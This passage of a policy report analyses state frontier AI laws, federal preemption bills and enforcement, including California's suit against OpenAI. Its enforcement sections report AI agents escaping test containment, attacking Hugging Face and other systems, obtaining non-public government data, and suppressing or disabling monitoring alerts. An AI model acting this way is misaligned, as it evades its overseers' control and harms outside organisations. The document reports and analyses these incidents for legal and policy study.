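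The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Very few of them deal with frontier developers. A law on automated hiring might discourage an employer from using AI, but SB 53 requires nothing of an employer that merely uses a chatbot. SB 53 could slow adoption only indirectly, for instance by delaying a new model or raising its price. Its duty to publish a system card is unlikely to do much of either, because developers mostly published system cards already. The $600 billion figure is therefore poor evidence about the three frontier laws, even if its assumptions are right for state AI laws as a whole.

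No developer appears to have published what it spends complying with these laws. The duplicated work described above is modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. It consists of a few extra copies of each incident report and quarterly summary, and two ownership filings. The ownership filings may be the most tedious part, because a privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did so in the previous five years. The Illinois audit will probably cost much more, but it adds a duty rather than repeating one, and a single national law could require it too.

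Large developers' behavior also suggests they can bear the cost. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of SB 315, although they already had to comply with California's law and would soon have to comply with New York's. Their approval is weaker evidence about developers just above the revenue threshold, which have the same duties but smaller legal departments. Each developer's share of the administrative costs in New York and Illinois could also be substantial if either state builds a large office.

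Industry's argument is stronger about the future, because the state laws could diverge further. In Gluck's (2026) *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the main differences between the first two laws are already New York's additions. New York's office can add more without new legislation, including requirements to provide information after an incident or to submit frameworks directly. If California's legislature changes its definitions, neither of the other states has to follow. For example, if California lowered its compute threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations, a developer could have to publish a transparency report in California for a model that New York and Illinois did not cover.

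## Can the federal government replace the state laws?

Congress can override the state laws by statute, but as of early December 2026 it has not done so. President Trump has tried to get a similar result through lawsuits, funding conditions and pressure on state legislators. His administration helped stop a bill in Utah, and Colorado rewrote its AI law while the Justice Department was suing over it. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are intact. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing their own safety duties on AI developers, but one of its two main sponsors is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

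### How preemption works

The U.S. Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute displaces state laws that contradict it. Lawyers call this preemption, and it takes three forms:

- *Express preemption*: Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject.
- *Conflict preemption*: a company cannot obey the federal and the state law at once, or the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.
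- *Field preemption*: Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left the states no room, as the Supreme Court held for nuclear safety in 1983.

Each form of preemption requires a federal law. A federal agency's regulations can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to write them. No federal statute requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents, so there is currently little federal law for SB 53 to conflict with.

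An executive order cannot fill this gap, because it instructs federal officials and does not bind states. The president can tell the attorney general to sue California, but a court would then have to find that the state's law violates the Constitution or a federal statute. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote in December 2025 that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

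Even without a new statute, the administration can also argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Developers sell the same models nationwide, so they could argue that California is in effect regulating the whole country.

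*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes this argument difficult. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise almost all the pork Californians eat. The Court refused to strike down a law merely because it changes how companies elsewhere do business. The three frontier laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would probably have to prove that the burden clearly exceeds the local benefits. That would be hard while the extra work is mostly filing the same reports more than once. The argument would be stronger if two states imposed requirements so contradictory that no developer could offer the same model in both.

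### What the administration and its allies have tried

Republicans first tried to get preemption through Congress by attaching it to other bills. They put a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they would try again with the annual defense bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), but that attempt also failed. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* describes a third plan, to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills. No such provision has become law.

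Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, creating an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cuts off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the money in BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband networks. They lose access only to non-deployment funds, the money that does not go to building networks. This puts pressure on a state's budget, but a state willing to give up the money can keep its law. Whether any state has lost funds this way does not appear to be public.

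The best-known litigation concerns Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Unlike the frontier laws, it dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

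The administration therefore got a weaker law in Colorado but no precedent to use against other states. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the weakening, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act in 2025. No federal suit against the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws appears to be public.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried a different theory, arguing in a proposed policy statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. It voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comments on the statement, which uses the Colorado act as its example even though the state had replaced it almost seven weeks earlier. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency reads the law, and courts would not have to agree. The statement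 was still a proposal at the end of November.

Political pressure worked faster in Utah. State representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. In a letter on February 12, 2026, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it considered HB 286 "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia, a Republican like the president, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, so the letter evidently did not turn most Republican voters there against him.

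On March 20 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and set out a framework for what it should contain. The framework has no legal force either. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concluded that overriding the states would take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Two members of the House had just proposed such a compromise.

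### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes duties that resemble California's. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Developers would publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger.

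The draft went further than California on audits. Large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by CAISI, to check whether they followed their frameworks and whether the frameworks were good enough. The draft also barred retaliation against employees and contractors who reported a violation of federal AI law, with double back pay as one remedy. Judging by the summary's wording, it would not have covered reports of dangers that broke no law, which SB 53 protects when safety staff make them.

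In return, states could not have enforced laws specifically targeting the development of AI models for three years after enactment. General laws, common-law claims and rules on how people use AI would still have applied. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this language could displace all three frontier laws. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the ban would also cover AB 2013, California's training-data law, and parts of SB 942, its law on watermarks for AI-generated content.

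Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions and introduced them as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. Other parts of the draft became eleven bills that cleared the House Science Committee that month, though none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

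### What the July bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue, both measured over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue could therefore count as large under the federal bill but not under the state laws.

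The bill also covers more incidents, because it drops most of the injury requirements in the state laws. Developers would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The bill does not define loss of control, but agents that escape a test and break into another company fit the ordinary meaning, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A frontier developer of any size could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

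The bill is weaker than SB 53 on false statements. It forbids only knowing inaccuracies in transparency reports, while SB 53 also covers careless false statements and those made outside the reports.

Under the bill, large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks, under rules that closely resemble those in Illinois. Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organization to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The bill calls safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This substantive standard is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic.

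The organization would send a report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. It could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue it only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to 10 years in prison. SB 53 gives no official this power. The bill would also bar federal officials,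 including the president, from restricting a frontier model on these grounds in any other way.

The July bill contains no whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that employees would have no way to report violations. State law might partly fill the gap. The bill does not list retaliation among the subjects on which it overrides state law, so SB 53's labor provisions would probably survive, and California's general whistleblower statute already covers reports that an employer has broken federal law.

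### What would happen to state laws

The July bill narrowed the ban on state laws to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. AB 2013 would probably survive, because its disclosures about training data do not concern catastrophic risk. But the sponsors removed the three-year limit, so the ban would be permanent.

The ban's wording would invite lawsuits. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas, but the bill does not define "new". If it means obligations created after the bill passes, the three existing laws could survive. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, states could perhaps keep enforcing matching duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which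 suggests that the sponsors meant to displace them. A state could also argue that a reporting duty is procedural and not "substantive", but that reading would leave the ban with almost no effect.

The ban also has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. On a plain reading, developers could spend months without state or federal rules on these subjects.

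Trahan's November 19 outline would replace the ban with a floor, so the federal law would leave more protective state laws in place, but it would override weaker ones. She has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

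| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in emergencies | 72 hours, or 24 hours in emergencies | Expanded; deadline not public |
| Outside checks | Licensed organizations for large developers | Annual audit for large developers; licensed organizations for very large ones | Adds audits of AI-led model development |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law | No provision | Not public |
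| State laws | No laws targeting model development | No new duties on three subjects | Stricter laws stand |
| Duration of limits on states | Three years | No end date | Not public |

### New York's 72-hour deadline

Suppose a developer learns at 10 a.m. on June 1 of facts that make it reasonable to believe that its model escaped control and injured someone. Under New York's law alone, the developer would have to report to DFS by 10 a.m. on June 4.

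The June draft would have given the developer until June 16, unless someone else was in imminent danger, and the report would have gone to CAISI. For three years, New York could not have enforced its shorter deadline, although its attorney general could have asked to receive the federal report. But *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the draft preserved state authority over activities at or after a model's deployment, so New York could have argued that its rule still covered incidents involving models already on the market.

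Under the July bill, the report would be due on June 4, as in New York, but it would go to the Commerce Department. If courts read the ban as the sponsors apparently intend, New York could no longer enforce its own deadline or shorten it to 48 hours. Its attorney general could receive the report and sue for the federal penalty, but DFS would lose its role.

Under a floor, the result depends on the federal deadline. If Congress returned to 15 days, New York's 72 hours would stand and the developer would report by June 4. If Congress chose 24 hours, the federal deadline would control. If it kept 72 hours, the two deadlines would match, and Congress would have to specify in the final text whether the developer files one report or two.

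Whole laws are harder to compare than deadlines. New York's maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, three times the July bill's figure, but the federal penalty grows every day. New York also does not require a report of stolen model weights unless someone is hurt. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision. A federal floor might still reduce paperwork if the states used their existing powers to accept equivalent federal rules.

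### Who wants what

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wants a single set of national rules and, as described earlier, attributes large economic benefits to it. When Connecticut's legislature passed a broad AI bill in 2026, CCIA asked the governor to veto it and warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment", Broadband Breakfast reports, but he signed it. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the White House framework in March but cautioned that rules "not calibrated for risk" could face legal challenges. CCIA was not among the nine groups that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the July bill. A federal floor would give CCIA less of what it wants, since developers would have to follow the federal law and still watch for stricter state laws.

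Other trade groups accepted more regulation in exchange for preemption. Hendrix lists the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council as supporters of the June draft, which contained both.

On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze, warning that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". They worried that companies could use it against laws it was not meant to block, because a company can claim that almost any AI rule affects how it develops its models. Fiefia signed the letter and has acknowledged concern about a patchwork of state laws, but he wants states to coordinate them.

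In its recorded objections, EPIC mainly opposes preemption by executive action, arguing that the president and the FTC lack the power to preempt state laws. It also objects to weak rules, and called the March framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". A federal statute would answer the objection about legal power, but not the one about weak rules.

The sponsors say the July bill would replace many sets of rules with one stronger set. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored it, praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Narrowing the ban evidently won over some critics. According to Capitol Releases, Trahan said that Congress "needs to act before the next major incident" as she announced the support of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticized preemption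 in the June draft.

### Prospects in the new Congress

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By late November Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress in January.

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a federal floor in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and a floor would leave many of the differences between state laws in place. A ban on state laws would be closer to what he wants but hard to pass in a Democratic House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026),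 Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings for legislation, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The bill also faces competing proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. Lieu and his fellow chairs of a House AI commission said that the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", so Democrats may not unite behind Trahan's version. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will join the House in January and wants federal safety standards, independent verification and whistleblower protections.

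Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Each new state law on frontier AI would strengthen the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules, but it would also give more state officials a law to defend against preemption.

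## Who has enforced these rules, and with what result?

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have publicly found that a frontier developer broke the new state laws or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. California has gone furthest, suing OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' attacks on outside computer systems, but apparently under older laws that apply to any business. The European Commission has demanded information from dozens of companies and reportedly plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January 2027.

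### Powers and penalties

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Attorney general, with DFS as supervisor | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
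| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine is $150 million, 150 times what California can seek for one violation of SB 53. A frontier developer with $200 million in revenue could owe up to €15 million in the EU, while SB 53 has no fine for a company of that size. California's penalties can add up, however, because each violation counts separately.

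Besides fining a provider, the Commission can require it to hand over documents, evaluate its model if the documents are not enough, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq. A company that ignores a request or answers it inaccurately risks a fine for that alone. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparable powers over a model, though he can issue subpoenas under his general powers.

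Private parties have little role in enforcement. Customers, competitors and victims such as Hugging Face cannot sue for the penalties in the three state acts. Employees in California can sue over retaliation, but not over a developer's breach of its own framework. California cities cannot write stricter rules either, because the State Assembly added a clause to SB 53 that preempts local regulation of frontier models. In the EU, a firm that builds on someone else's model has a right to complain to the AI Office. A complaint can give the office grounds to start asking questions, but it doesn't decide whether anyone broke the law.

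Outsiders can still sue under other laws. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public-interest nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack in a California state court on September 29, seven weeks before the state did.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of that month he served a subpoena on OpenAI. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. Less than seven weeks later, Bonta filed a complaint in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, it is the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

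IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims. The first rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

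The second claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous, and Bonta likewise alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous when it tested them. But lead paint was already in people's homes, whereas the known victims of OpenAI's agents are particular organizations, and much of the state's argument concerns attacks that have not happened, such as one on a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI will probably contest whether this is enough to establish a public nuisance.

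According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office calls these "cyber incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that they are cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. At least one other case looks serious. The state alleges that in June agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, including a health statistics portal.

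Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a further allegation about models used inside the company. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

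Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants each defendant to pay up to $2,500 per violation. The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and allows for others to be added.

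If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher, because courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a misleading statement reached. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

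OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading laboratories had found. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, the organizations it had notified and its stronger safeguards. Pusateri has some support from Bonta, who said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But other companies' failures would be a weak defense if the state proved that OpenAI had misled the public about its own.

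The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Pusateri denied that the company had stonewalled, saying it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reports that the complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give briefings without answering the questions it was asked.

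The case may resolve that dispute first, through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. OpenAI set the limits of the outside review it commissioned in August, but a judge would decide what it had to produce in discovery. Myrow cautions that the public may see little of this evidence if the parties settle before trial. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

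### What the apparent absence of SB 53 means

IBTimes UK, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describe the complaint without mentioning a claim under SB 53. Judging by these reports, California appears to have brought its first major case about frontier AI safety without using the law it passed for that purpose. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute.

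That would not mean that OpenAI complied with SB 53. Prosecutors pick the claims that are easiest to prove, and the older laws are easier to use here. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, so most or all of the 80 cases would probably not qualify. The law's ban on misleading statements is closer to the state's allegations, but it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about their frameworks. The state would have to connect a promise of "constant oversight" to one of these. The Unfair Competition Law requires no such connection. Its language is deliberately broad, according to the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*. It also lets a court order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines.

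Of the allegations, the one about disabled monitoring fits SB 53 best, because the act covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The state would still need to show both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. If the case continues without an SB 53 claim, no court will interpret those phrases, and developers will have to keep guessing what they mean. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex has not led to a public ruling either.

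California learned of the 80 incidents because OpenAI disclosed the number to an attorney general who was investigating the company. SB 53's incident-reporting rules probably required OpenAI to report few of these incidents, if any.

### Other American investigations

Fifteen attorneys general from other states acted before California did, writing to Sam Altman on August 3, two weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack. None of their states has a law like SB 53, so their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), relies on consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes that OpenAI "may have violated".

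The letter makes three demands:

- OpenAI should preserve its records on the attack, on earlier intrusions and on any concerns about safeguards for testing.
- No employee should suffer for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities.
- OpenAI should stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks, until it shows that it can run them responsibly.

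The demand about employees goes beyond SB 53's protections in one respect, because it covers reports of "harmful" activities even when they pose no catastrophic danger. But a letter creates no new rights, and OpenAI broke no law merely by refusing a request in it. Destroying the records would be riskier, because a court could penalize the company for it in a later case.

The demand to stop testing is the most debatable. Developers run these tests to find out whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and a company that stopped them might unknowingly release a model that is good at hacking. The attorneys general asked for a pause rather than a permanent ban, and a pause is easier to defend after a test in which the containment failed.

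On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI, turning a request for answers into a legal demand. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers.

At the federal level, the FTC is conducting an industry-wide inquiry, which an official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. Myrow presents it as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role. The FTC's main authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can pursue false claims about safety but cannot enforce the state frontier laws. Myrow notes that such inquiries can take years, and this one has not led to a public accusation against any developer.

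### Requests and possible investigations in the EU

The Commission has so far enforced the AI Act only through *requests for information*, in which it asks a company to show how it complies. A formal proceeding would mean that the Commission is investigating a suspected violation, and only a decision at the end of that proceeding could establish that a violation occurred.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
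|---|---|
| August 2 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| August 29 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| October to early November | The AI Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' escapes |
| November 24 | The Commission receives the two companies' replies |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are planned |

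According to Mondaq, one of the two groups of August requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that they include some of the most advanced developers.

The other group went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The duty to publish summaries had begun more than a year earlier. A missing summary is not always a violation, since models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, the number suggests that many smaller providers had paid little attention to the rule while nobody could fine them.

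Accounts differ on when the Commission began asking about escaped agents. Bloomberg's sources say October, while Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent specific questions the previous Friday, November 6, according to ECO. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and also wants to know how the companies have changed their risk assessments since the summer.

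Some headlines already called this an investigation in October, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, although the article describes requests for information. It also reports that on October 9 Virkkunen told the AI Office's scientific panel about losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators as well. The known questions about specific incidents went only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

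Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission could open proceedings against both companies in December or delay the decision until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Politis' *Έρευνες από την ΕΕ για τους κολοσσούς της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. Neither company is therefore known to be under formal investigation, and neither has been fined.

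If proceedings start, the companies will have a serious legal argument, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing that takes place before a model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said, in effect, that the rules do not apply while a model is being tested but begin to apply if it gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead that the escapes could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

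The official's theory is awkward because it would bring a developer under the Act only after its containment had failed. It would also require the Commission to show an effect in the EU, which may be why the Commission asked whether the attacks had reached European organizations. The Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI could say that the unreleased model was never on any market.

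The companies could also contest a fine on the grounds that the attacks predate the Commission's enforcement powers. They would not have that defense if their answers in November turned out to be false or incomplete.

### What Cal OES and DFS face in January

Cal OES has accepted incident reports since SB 53 took effect, but the law did not require the agency to publish any figures in the first year. The agency's first anonymized summary is due on January 1, 2027, as is the attorney general's first summary of employees' reports.

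New York's new office in DFS starts work under the RAISE Act the same day. Large developers already operating in New York need their disclosure statements on file by then, or they risk the daily penalty. Developers' main duties, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, are in the act itself and do not depend on rules from the office. If a company learned at noon on Friday, January 1 that its model had probably caused a critical safety incident, its report would be due at noon on Monday, so DFS needs a working channel and staff to read reports over the holiday weekend.

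The office also has to set a budget before it can bill developers for their shares. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general must be ready to receive incident reports on January 1 as well.

Cal OES's first count of critical safety incidents will be easy to misread. In 2026, OpenAI told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control. If Cal OES still reports no critical safety incidents for that year, the reason could be that developers failed to report them, or equally that almost nothing they saw met the definition.
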